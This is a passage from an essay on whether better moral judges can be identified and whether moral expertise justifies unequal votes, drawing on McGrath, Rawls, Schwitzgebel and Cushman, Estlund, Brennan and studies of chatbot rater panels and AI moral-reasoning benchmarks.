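The untrained model came last, which suggests that the test partly measures ordinary competence in conversation. GPT-5.2 was also the only judge. Its five rankings of the same answers mostly agreed, and it only slightly favoured longer replies, but consistent rankings can still reflect a misreading of what the public meant. The 1,000 Americans who wrote the constitution were broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, but they may differ from people who declined to take part. The experiment shows that changing the mix of raters can change a chatbot's behaviour, but not yet that the change brings the chatbot closer to what Americans value.

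### What would show that weights had worked

A convincing test of weighting on a moral question needs a better sample to compare the weighted one against. Researchers could ask a volunteer panel and people at randomly chosen addresses the same questions about assisted dying or the treatment of animals, using payments and repeated visits to keep refusals low. They would fix the weights before seeing any answers, then report how much of the gap between the two samples the weights removed.

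Suppose 36 percent of people in the reference survey approve, compared with 51 percent in the earlier sample of 100 people. Weights that move the estimate to 42 percent would remove 9 of the 15 points of error, or 60 percent, which is twice the share that Pew's best procedure removed. Success on one question would be weak evidence that the weights work in general. In Pew's tests, adding political characteristics reduced the average error but slightly increased the error on questions about personal finance. A fair test would need dozens of moral questions, including some that have little to do with party politics.

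Some people would refuse the reference survey too, so it should also test the assumption that people who refuse resemble people in the same group who answer. Researchers could pick some of the refusers at random and offer them much more money. Suppose 30 percent of the non-graduates who answered at once approve of a policy. If the same share of the non-graduates who answer for the larger payment approve, the assumption gains support for that question. If only 20 percent approve, the assumption fails, and the researchers learn the size of the error. The views of people who refuse even the larger payment would remain unknown.

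In a few cases, pollsters can check weighted surveys of moral views against referendum results, as they do with elections. About two-thirds of voters in Ireland supported removing the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018, and a similar share in New Zealand supported legal assisted dying in 2020. These results cover only people who voted and only the wording on the ballot, so a survey that matched them might still be wrong about non-voters or about a slightly different law.

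To test whether representativeness improves chatbots, the researchers would need to train models on ratings from many panels, some filled by quota and some drawn at random from the same pool, with the same number of raters and passes through the data. People from the target population, including some whom online panels rarely reach, would then judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If they consistently preferred replies from the quota panels' models, representativeness would be the likely reason.

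## Whether better moral judges can be identified

Someone who wants to give better moral judges extra votes needs to know how often each judge is right, and must therefore first decide what it means to be right about a moral question. A pollster who doubts a weighted estimate, by contrast, can look for a better survey to compare it with.

### What "more correct" could mean

According to *moral realism*, moral questions have answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks, as questions in physics do. If so, one judge is better than another if she gives the true answer more often, and the formula for the best voting weights applies unchanged. Sarah McGrath, a Princeton philosopher who starts from this view, explains in Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath* that it makes moral experts possible because some people are probably better placed than others to find the answers.

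According to relativism, the truth of a moral claim depends on the values of a person or a culture. If it depends on each person's own values, other people can correct someone only by pointing out what her values imply. If it depends on a culture's moral code, the expert is whoever knows the code best, and a representative survey that counts everyone equally may be a better guide to the code than any single person.

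According to *expressivism*, an early version of which was Ayer's view, a moral judgment expresses an attitude or a plan. If calling something wrong is much like booing it, it would be odd to consult an expert about what is wrong. Later expressivists try to explain why people nevertheless argue about morality and accuse one another of mistakes. McGrath points out that the more of this ordinary talk they can explain, the more easily they can accept that some people are better moral judges than others. She makes a similar point about constructivists, who think the right answers are those a certain procedure would produce, such as asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. Some people would presumably carry out the procedure better than others, just as some are better at arithmetic.

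A sceptic who thinks there are no moral truths can still rank judges by how well they know the facts, how rarely they contradict themselves, and whether they apply the same rules to strangers as to friends. If someone condemns a strike by nurses and praises an identical strike by doctors, the sceptic can say she judged badly without saying whether either strike was right. However, these standards do not provide the number required for the voting formula. A well-informed racist who applied his principles consistently could score highly on knowing the facts and avoiding contradiction.

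In a paper on AI systems, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark could measure whether a system's decisions are morally correct, and that researchers who propose such tests usually assume moral realism without defending it. But realism would not be enough to make the tests work, because every moral question could have a correct answer and we could still lack a list of those answers to score decisions against.

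### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), tried to define "competent moral judges" without assuming that any moral theory is true. A competent judge has four characteristics:

- She has normal intelligence. Rawls did not ask for more, because he thought ordinary people have as much moral insight as brilliant ones.
- She knows how the world works and what common actions are likely to lead to.
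- She is reasonable: she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind and allows for her own prejudices.
- She understands the interests that conflict in a case, partly by imagining what it would be like to have them.

Rawls also set conditions on the judgments. A judgment counts only if the judge has looked into the facts, has nothing to gain or fear from it, feels certain of it and would make it again later. She must not have derived it from an ethical theory, because Rawls wanted to use such judgments to test theories.

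The definition avoids circularity because it does not depend on what the judge concludes. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both qualify and still disagree about assisted dying. It is not completely neutral, since someone who thinks good judgment comes from obeying scripture could object to the requirement of an open mind. It also sets a minimum that a large share of adults could meet at their best. That might help in choosing a jury, but it does not justify giving one competent judge three votes and another only one.

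According to *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, some definitions that do not presuppose a moral theory have a different fault. They reduce moral expertise to competence in philosophy. The paper compares them with accounts on which a moral expert is someone who reliably acts well, even if she cannot explain her decisions. Those accounts count the wise grandmother who never read Kant as an expert. But somebody then has to define acting well, and the definition may reflect one culture's ideal or an outdated one.

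### The checking problem

McGrath contrasts ethics with fields where even non-experts can independently check who is reliable. Anyone can check a weather forecast by going outside, and a customer who knows nothing about shoemaking can tell whether her shoes hurt. In ethics, Peter Singer is a utilitarian and Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, so they will sometimes give different answers. To decide which of them is more reliable, we have to use our own moral judgment, which is not an independent check.

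*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out the fuller argument that McGrath made in 2008. McGrath gave two reasons for thinking that nobody can currently identify moral experts. The first is that there is no uncontroversial independent check, and the second is that philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without coming to agree. People do not even agree on what good training would be. It might be taking ethics courses, or growing up among virtuous people who spend little time on arguments.

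A simple model shows how much depends on the person doing the checking. Suppose a tester gives two judges a series of yes-or-no moral questions and marks them against her own answers. If she is right with probability *q*, a judge is right with probability *p*, and they make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| How often the tester is right | Agreement with a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with a judge who is right 60% of the time |
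|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

The excellent tester needs about 25 questions, and the mediocre one more than 450, before the expected gap between the two judges is twice its standard error. The bad tester tends to prefer the worse judge, and asking more questions makes her more confident in that choice. As Pierson and Gibert put it to McGrath, the people who can recognise moral experts are those who need them least. If the tester and a judge share a prejudice, the result is worse than the table suggests, because she marks the resulting mistakes as correct.

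Baum finds the same gap in the idea that a crowd is wise. Some people favour asking many individuals about ethics because they expect a crowd to give better results than one person, but "better" needs a standard. If the standard is what the crowd thinks, the argument is circular. Otherwise, the standard has to come from a moral view that somebody chose beforehand. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, agree with him that developers who combine people's views still have to make moral choices, and add that combining views often hides those choices.

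In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from GPT-4o, a language model, and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters had no answer key either. Their ratings combine how much they agreed with the advice and how well written they thought it was. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings, so a high rating partly shows that the training worked. Patients may likewise prefer a charming doctor to a competent one, but a hospital can check their ratings against how many patients recover.

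### Indirect evidence of good judgment

McGrath regards the difference between ethics and weather forecasting as one of degree, and suggests identifying better moral judges by their track records. If you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and you have usually come to agree with her after more thought and experience, you have some reason to think she is right about the next question, even though she still seems wrong to you.

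If you come to share a friend's moral views after reflection, that is better evidence of her judgment than whether she agrees with you now, because you are using considered judgments to assess earlier ones. But she may be persuasive rather than wise, and people also pick up opinions from those they admire or live with. The evidence is more convincing if your new views survived hearing the best arguments against them, preferably when she was not in the room. The organiser of a national vote could hardly collect such personal evidence.

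The same test can be run publicly, using the historical record. Jeremy Bentham argued that animals' suffering matters, and Mill argued for women's equality, long before most people agreed. Both were utilitarians, and Pierson and Gibert asked whether their record makes today's utilitarians likely to be moral experts. McGrath granted that such a record counts in utilitarians' favour, but said it would have to be compared with the records of Kantians and others.

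A fair comparison would also have to include theorists' failures. Mill worked for the East India Company for most of his career and wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians". The comparison also depends on present-day opinion, so a society whose values had become worse would honour different pioneers. Much reform did not begin with theorists. McGrath cites the rapid change in attitudes to same-sex couples in the 1990s, which she attributes partly to popular public figures coming out as gay.

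The factual parts of moral questions are much easier to check. McGrath distinguishes *pure* moral deference, in which you accept someone's moral judgment because you think she judges better, from *impure* deference, in which you accept it because she knows more of the facts. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the historian's knowledge of what each of them did. Researchers can score this factual expertise. Before a vote on prison sentences, for example, they could ask the supposed experts to predict how many prisoners will reoffend under each policy, and later check who was right.

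Reasons to distrust a judge are also easier to find than reasons to trust one. Pressed by another philosopher, Nathan King, McGrath accepted that abolitionists had good grounds for thinking they were better placed to judge slavery than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had probably distorted the opponents' judgment. People could see this without first settling whether slavery was wrong, since financial interests distort views on many subjects where the truth is easier to establish.

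### Order, wording and the judgments of philosophers

Experimenters can test one kind of reliability without knowing the right answers. The right answer to a moral question should not depend on which question came before it, so if people's answers change with the order of the questions, some of those answers must be wrong.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several others. Others compared active with passive harm, or asked about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver is more to blame if he happens to kill someone. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally.

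The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Sixty-two percent supported the doctrine when a case of diverting a trolley came first, and 46 percent did when a case of pushing a man in front of a trolley came first.

In 2015 the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, tried to find philosophers who were immune to such biases. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

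One scenario described a disease that would kill 800 people. Programme A would save 200 of them for certain. Programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many would die. Another version was about a nuclear accident, and the researchers combined the results.

| Group | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
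|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

If one of the two programmes really is the right choice, philosophers picked it at most 56 percent of the time, averaged over the two wordings. (That is the average of 32 and 79. If the safe programme is right, the figure is 44 percent.)

Order had a similar effect on the trolley cases. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases as morally alike when the diversion came first and 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The larger shift among ethicists may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that their judgments were more stable. People who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said they already had settled opinions, were no more stable either. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people spent on the trolley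 cases but did not reduce the effect of order.

These are good experiments, with samples large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers as a group, but the effect of order on support for double effect did not reappear in 2015. Some of the response to wording may also be reasonable, if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", although Schwitzgebel and Cushman give reasons to doubt that this explains their results. More importantly, philosophers do not normally settle a question in two minutes. They would compare the two versions, notice the conflict and argue about it for years. The results are therefore evidence against trusting a philosopher's first reaction more than anyone else's, but weaker evidence about her considered view.

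Later work is slightly more favourable to ethicists. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes a preregistered experiment on five kinds of framing. In one case, a man can make a noise that diverts a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the swimmers "being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The difference in wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on moral philosophers. The philosophers were still influenced by whether the disease problem was worded in terms of people being saved or people dying.

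Across all five cases, the average effect was smaller for philosophers than for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers also acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for multiple tests. So philosophers' advantage may be real, but it is small and hard to predict. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had argued that philosophers' intuitions deserve special trust only if they are both different from and better than other people's. In this experiment they were not very different. However, Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign in either group of a bias that Tobia's team had reported in philosophers, that of judging one's own actions differently from someone else's, so some of the evidence against philosophers is also uncertain.

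### How ethicists behave

If studying ethics improved people's judgment, one might expect it to improve their conduct too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), a survey of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. They asked about conduct such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and could check some answers against records.

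| Group | Think regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue. Their behavior is weak evidence about their judgment. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose patients do not conclude that smoking is safe. The behavior does count against the view that moral expertise is a trained way of living, at least if philosophy departments are supposed to provide the training.

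### How much philosophers disagree

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, through the website PhilPapers. About 1,800 replied, or 23 percent of those invited. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
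| Is early abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five others? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is eating meat permissible in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, about 45% |

They were also divided among the main theories. Virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism each had the support of 30 to 40 percent, and some people chose more than one.

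Disagreement limits how reliable a group can be. If eating meat is either permissible or not, at most 52 percent of the philosophers who took a side are right. A randomly chosen philosopher is at best barely better than a coin flip on this question, and the voting formula would give her almost no weight. But agreement does not guarantee reliability. The 82 percent who accept early abortion may all be right, or they may share a mistake common among people who become philosophers.

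Singh describes such disagreement as a major challenge for moral realists, because one would expect experts to move towards consensus. One reply is that philosophers concentrate on hard questions and seldom discuss whether torture for fun is wrong. Pierson and Gibert note that philosophers' careers also depend on publishing new objections, which rewards disagreement. McGrath suspects that the conflict has a deeper source, since ordinary morality contains both a concern to reduce suffering and a belief that some ways of reducing it are forbidden. She therefore rejects Singer's qualifications as too weak. Many professors who meet all of them contradict one another, and an attentive undergraduate could meet them too.

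### When rival groups claim to see further

Suppose a church, a philosophy department and a council of elders each claim to judge moral questions best, and each has its own test to prove it. Philosophers call someone your *epistemic peer* on a question if, as far as you could tell before learning her answer, she is as likely as you are to be right. According to the *equal-weight view*, a general theory of disagreement that Adam Elga and David Christensen defended in 2007, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own.

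In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither should assume that the other made the mistake just because they disagree. The voting formula gives the same result because equally reliable judges have equal weights, so their opposite votes cancel out.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* considers why it seems strange to become a vegetarian only because one's wife says that eating meat is wrong. Its explanation is that most people regard others as their peers in ethics, and deferring to a peer is odd on any subject.

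Elga thought that the equal-weight view often does not apply to moral disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so each side already considers the other less reliable and need not treat it as a peer. This may allow individuals to keep their convictions, but it does not help someone who has to divide votes between the church and the department, since each would give itself more. Thomas Kelly rejects the equal-weight view itself, arguing that whoever assessed the evidence correctly is justified in being more confident than whoever did not. The organiser of the vote cannot apply this argument without knowing who assessed the evidence correctly.

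Sherman shows that treating everybody as a peer has uncomfortable results. In a 2014 Gallup poll, a large majority of Americans thought that cloning humans was wrong. Sherman tentatively disagrees, but the equal-weight view would require him to become confident that they were right. He would also have to doubt his support for same-sex marriage if people everywhere count as peers, and might even have to doubt that slavery was wrong if the dead count too.

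Sherman therefore looks for advantages that opponents could recognise. He can say that he has studied ethics, that he knows many gay people, or that he has heard moving sermons on equality at a Unitarian church. His opponents would reply that the sermons indoctrinated him and the company corrupted him. He proposes that an advantage should count only under three conditions:

1. Most people who have a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
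2. Those who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it.
3. There is a plausible explanation of why they have not noticed.

Willingness to consider that one might be wrong seems to be a mark of a better moral judge, because people who refuse to do so cannot correct their mistakes. Training in how to spot misleading statistics and stereotypes seems to be another. Choosing criteria this way is sensible and leads to a list much like Rawls's. Sherman believes that most people with these advantages support same-sex marriage and equality for women, but he relies on his impression, not a survey. A researcher could measure the traits with tests that both sides had accepted in advance, and then see how the high scorers vote. As with Althaus's estimates of informed opinion, though, something other than the measured traits might explain their votes.

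### Skill in argument

There is better evidence that some people reason well about moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and another in which graduate students in philosophy were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophical training may not be the cause, since people who enjoy puzzles may be more likely to study philosophy. In a third study, a 40-hour course in logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on a standard reasoning task. However, the cause does not matter if the aim is only to identify good reasoners.

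*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, suggests that experts can also grade moral reasoning without grading the conclusion. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an answer identifies a particular consideration or explains how it weighs one consideration against another. To check the criteria, experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions.

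The scores separated good reasoning from bad, but good arguments on opposite sides scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The test was small, with only thirty dilemmas. People with similar training wrote both the criteria and the arguments, so a Confucian scholar or a rabbi might grade the arguments differently. The researchers also picked dilemmas that were hard to decide, and on such questions two people with perfect scores could still vote against each other.

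There is much better evidence that some people are experts in moral argument and the relevant facts than that some people reach better moral verdicts. Someone organising a vote on assisted dying could use tests of reasoning and knowledge to choose who writes the briefing or questions the witnesses. But those tests would not measure how often the people chosen are right about assisted dying, which she would need to know to calculate how many extra votes to give them.

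## Whether moral expertise would justify more votes

Suppose a test could identify people who are right about moral questions more often than others. The voting formula would give those people more votes, because that would make a correct result more likely. But everyone else would have to live under the result, and greater accuracy may not justify imposing it on them.

### Knowing better and being in charge

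The American philosopher David Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that it is not. The book develops his 2003 paper *Why Not Epistocracy?* and divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on how people made them.
2. A relatively small number of people know that standard better than the rest.
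3. Their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

*Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the argument, notes that many democrats reject the first claim because they see political answers as a matter of preference, and that others reject the second because they think everyone is about equally knowledgeable. Estlund accepts both. Anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already believes a moral truth in the sense he needs. The second claim does not require infallible experts. It is also compatible with equal respect, since upbringing and education obviously affect people's judgment.

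He rejects the third claim and calls the step from knowledge to authority the *expert/boss fallacy*. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis.

Estlund argues that expertise alone cannot supply that basis, because political power must meet what he calls the *qualified acceptability requirement*. Under this requirement, nobody may rule others, or use force against them, without a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Meeting the requirement is necessary for a government to be legitimate, but not sufficient. Crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule another, do not qualify, but many mistaken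 views do. Even if the pope knows God's will, the state may not force atheists to follow Catholic doctrine for that reason, because an atheist's objection counts whether or not God exists.

Extra votes for moral experts fail this requirement if some qualified point of view could deny that the chosen people judge better. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund applied the argument to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had criticised voters' grasp of economics. Caplan might think that economists know best and so should have more votes. Estlund replied that, given the history of such arrangements, a reasonable citizen could doubt that economists know best, and that the extra votes would then fail the requirement even if the doubt were mistaken.

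Estlund's argument is stronger because moral judges are hard to check. Without an independent check, a person can doubt the supposed experts without ignoring any evidence. The argument therefore works best against experts who exist but cannot prove their expertise to everyone. If indisputable evidence supported a test of moral expertise, Estlund's objection would no longer apply, and defenders of equal votes would have to rely on arguments like Kolodny's about social standing.

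Equal votes also need a justification, because majorities force their decisions on other people. Estlund argues that unequal votes need an additional one. Under majority rule, the losing side is subject to the winning side on that one decision, but unequal votes also place some people formally and permanently under others. Unless someone can justify this extra relationship to all qualified points of view, votes should be equal.

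Estlund defends elections on grounds of accuracy as well as fairness. A coin toss would be just as fair, since everyone would equally have no influence on the result, and it would cost much less. He thinks people want elections partly because they expect voters to do better than a coin. He argues that democracy is the most accurate of the systems that every qualified point of view could accept, though systems outside that group may be more accurate.

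### Applying the requirement to itself

One objection to the requirement is that false views should not be able to block anything. If Christianity is true and supremely important, the objection goes, the state may require schools to teach it. Estlund points out that this argument needs a second premise, that the state may use force to teach any truth of such importance, and that this premise could be false even if Christianity is true. His reply shows that the requirement does not disregard truth, but he concedes that it does not show that the requirement is correct.

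A harder objection is that the requirement is itself part of a justification of political power. By its own standard, it must therefore be acceptable to every qualified point of view, yet many sensible people do not accept it.

Estlund explores the problem through a version in which only redheads' objections count. Many redheads would reject that version as absurd, so it would fail its own test. To pass, a version must name a group whose members all agree that only their objections count. A closed sect could meet that condition as easily as the reasonable citizens of a democracy, so agreement within a group cannot show that it is the right group.

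He concludes that defenders of the requirement must claim that their version is true, not just that the right people accept it. He also counts people as qualified only if they accept the correct version. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. A thoughtful, kind and well-informed person who believes that the wise should rule, no matter who objects, can no longer block the requirement, simply because she disagrees with it. Defenders of expert rule could likewise disqualify anyone who doubts the experts.

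Consistency therefore does not favour either side. Estlund's case depends on the moral claim that people should not have to obey on grounds they can reasonably reject, and on a view of which rejections are reasonable. He does not fully specify that view, and he openly assumes that someone can reasonably doubt the special moral wisdom of the pope or the Dalai Lama. Most people would probably agree, but they may be less sure that someone can reasonably refuse to believe that a judge with thirty years' experience understands fair punishment better than he does.

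### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, accepts the acceptability requirement but still favours restricting the vote. He claims only that incompetent people do not deserve to rule, not that experts do, and so he denies committing the expert/boss fallacy. He compares incompetent voters to a negligent jury, arguing that in both cases the person who has to live with a careless decision is the one with a complaint.

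Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that a voting examination would be unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about what it should test. It might fail a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. But he argues that universal suffrage is the worse injustice. He compares the examination to the voting age, which most people tolerate even though it excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds, and universal suffrage to a policy of enforcing jury verdicts even when everybody knows that the jurors ignored the evidence.

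The first comparison is weak. Everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age, so the rule treats people alike over a lifetime, whereas an examination could exclude the same people for good. Brennan replies that nearly anybody could pass with enough effort, and imagines companies selling preparation courses. But that effort would be harder to make for someone who works two jobs and can't afford a course.

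The comparison with juries may support a different remedy. Brennan insists that a jury's good record cannot excuse one careless verdict, so the right he describes applies to each decision. An examination cannot secure that right, because people who pass can still vote carelessly later. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* similarly argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent choice, and it places more of the duty on political parties. If every party on the ballot is sound, voters can choose competently without much difficulty. Mraz also denies that a right against incompetent rule implies a right to competent voters.

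Landa and Pevnick (2019) suggest another way to connect power with competence, defending representative democracy as an acceptable kind of epistocracy. Elected officials have far more power than ordinary citizens, but also stronger reasons to inform themselves, because their individual decisions are more likely to matter and voters can remove them. Brennan himself mentions the alternative of putting many questions in a constitution, beyond the reach of majorities.

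A court could overturn a law that a legislature passed without looking at the evidence, just as it can overturn a verdict, but none of these remedies gives anyone a second vote. The right to competent decisions is a good reason for limits and checks on power, but it supports unequal votes only if they would improve decisions more than the alternatives. Brennan admits that nobody knows how well examinations would work and suggests trying them first in one American state, such as New Hampshire.

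### The demographic objection

In his other main argument, Estlund questions the expected improvement. He accepts that a well-educated population would govern itself more wisely than a badly educated one. This seems close to a reason for giving the educated part of a population more votes.

He first considers the reply that nobody has to defer to graduates' moral conclusions, so nobody has to admit that graduates judge better. He rejects this because a person can consistently think that a method is generally more reliable but went wrong in a particular case. The reply would also count against educating everybody, since nobody has to defer to an educated public either.

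The *demographic objection* is his better reply. People who get an education may differ from everyone else in ways that cancel its benefits. If racists were more likely to go to university, graduates might judge racial questions worse than other people do, even if university had improved each graduate's judgment.

Political knowledge is not evenly spread. Brennan (2020) says in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* that surveys routinely find more of it among white people than Black people, rich people than poor people, employed people than unemployed people, and men than women.

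As an invented example, suppose 50 homeowners and 50 tenants vote on a rent law. Knowing enough to pass a test makes any voter 10 percentage points more likely to judge the law correctly. Homeowners are much more likely to pass, but they are 20 points less likely to judge the law correctly than tenants with the same knowledge.

| Group | Number who pass | Right, among those who pass | Number who fail | Right, among those who fail |
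|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 40 | 55% | 10 | 45% |
| Tenants | 10 | 75% | 40 | 65% |
| All | 50 | 59% | 50 | 61% |

The 50 people who pass are right less often than the 50 who fail, although knowledge helped every one of them. An electorate of all 100 would average 60 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for the selected group.

The obvious remedy is to reweight the selected group to match the population. Post-stratification gives each tenant who passes a weight of 2.5 and each homeowner who passes 0.625, so that each group has half the total weight. Average accuracy rises to 65 percent, so the test now improves the electorate.

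In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan gives two further replies, one to the complaint that unequal representation is unfair and one to the complaint that it leads to bad results. He rejects the first complaint because he thinks fairness does not require equal votes. Against the second, he argues that voters do not mostly vote for their own interests, so a privileged electorate would not simply serve itself. That helps if selfishness is the problem, but homeowners could misjudge a rent law in good faith because none of their friends rent.

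### Biases that nobody measured

Estlund imagines repeating the correction. After officials have adjusted the graduates for race, class and sex, someone asks about religion and then about sexual orientation, and officials can adjust for these too. But the remaining graduates may still include too many racists, and no practical survey could establish whether they do. Finally, someone suspects that the graduates share a trait that distorts their judgment and that nobody has thought of. Estlund argues that the history of privileged electorates makes even this suspicion reasonable enough to count as an objection.

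Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021) that the problem is broader than prejudice among the privileged. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because high risk is the usual reason for taking them. Similarly, knowledge may improve people's votes while the reasons they acquired it make their votes worse.

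One such reason is partisanship. Most people have little practical motive to study politics, so those who do may study it because they enjoy finding support for what they already believe. If the 50 homeowners in the table were partisans and the 50 tenants were everyone else, the figures would be the same, but no census records who follows politics for this reason. If partisans were equally common in every income group, weighting by income would leave the selected group's accuracy at 59 percent.

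A test for voters can remove correct votes even if the voters it selects have no faults. Suppose a minority distrusts one party because of how it treated them in the past, and the other party happens to be the better choice this time for unrelated reasons. If members of the minority pass the test less often, the test removes people who would have voted correctly.

Reweighting a competent electorate requires assuming that, within each group, people who pass the test differ from people who fail it only in what they know. If that assumption is false, the reweighting fails, just as corrective survey weights fail when the people in a group who answered think differently from those who refused. Althaus's estimates of informed opinion depend on the same assumption, which is why Ingham and Wiens do not accept Brennan's simulated oracle as a way around this problem.

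A lottery avoids the problem. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed drawing a random group of citizens before each election, teaching them about the issues, and letting only them vote. If everyone drawn takes part, they differ from the public only in their training. Brennan's version adds an exam after the course, and Ingham and Wiens point out that the exam brings back the selection problem. In López-Guerra's version, which resembles the deliberative polls described earlier, every member of the group has one vote.

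The objection also does not apply to many experts. Engineers choosing between two designs for a bridge may be richer than average, but wealth probably does not affect which design they think will stand up. If some of them own shares in one of the building firms, the organisers can exclude them. Far more of a person's circumstances affect her answer to a political question.

Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no reason to expect selected electorates to do better, not that they would do worse. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* applies the same reasoning in reverse to a country that already had an epistocracy. Such a country could not assume that equal votes would improve its decisions, because the new voters would bring unmeasured traits of their own. That seems right, so ignorance about results cannot by itself be a reason to prefer equal votes. The reasons have to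 come from elsewhere, such as Estlund's demand for a justification or the value of political equality.

### Literacy tests in the American South

All of this assumes that the examiners are honest. Brennan concedes that a party in power might use an examination to exclude its opponents, and American states have done much the same. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to read a section of it, or to understand or interpret one read to them, and an official chose the section and judged the answer.

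Officials across the South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting while letting white applicants through. In a 1966 decision, the Supreme Court described a white applicant in Louisiana who passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" when asked to interpret the state constitution. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the tests in much of the South, and Congress extended the ban nationwide in 1970.

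Estlund adds that even an honestly run test could have made decisions worse. Many poor Black southerners would have failed because they had been denied schooling, and the electorate would have lost the people who knew most about one of the country's gravest injustices.

Brennan hopes that citizens would watch the examiners closely, because citizens are quick to suspect plots to take away votes. But in the South, the citizens with most reason to complain about literacy tests were the ones the tests had kept off the electoral roll. A moral examination would be even easier to abuse, because an examiner could defend almost any mark as a judgment about the quality of the answer.

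### Taking votes away from the cruel

A system might give less weight, or none, to people with cruel or prejudiced views instead of giving more weight to good judges. This has some appeal because few people think that a wish to humiliate a minority deserves the same consideration as a wish to live in peace. Brennan also lists racist voting among his examples of an electorate acting unjustly.

Estlund's requirement does not support giving moral experts more votes. It disqualifies racist objections, but the people who raise them keep their votes. A racist cannot block a law by appealing to white supremacy, though he may still vote on that law and every other. Savulescu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they rejected the public's preference for sparing women in car crashes but kept the other answers of the people who held it.

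People disagree about who is cruel, just as they disagree about who has moral expertise. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may consider its defenders cruel, and those defenders may think the same of anyone who would force a woman to give birth. A test of prejudice would also reward lying, because prejudiced people would lose votes by answering truthfully.

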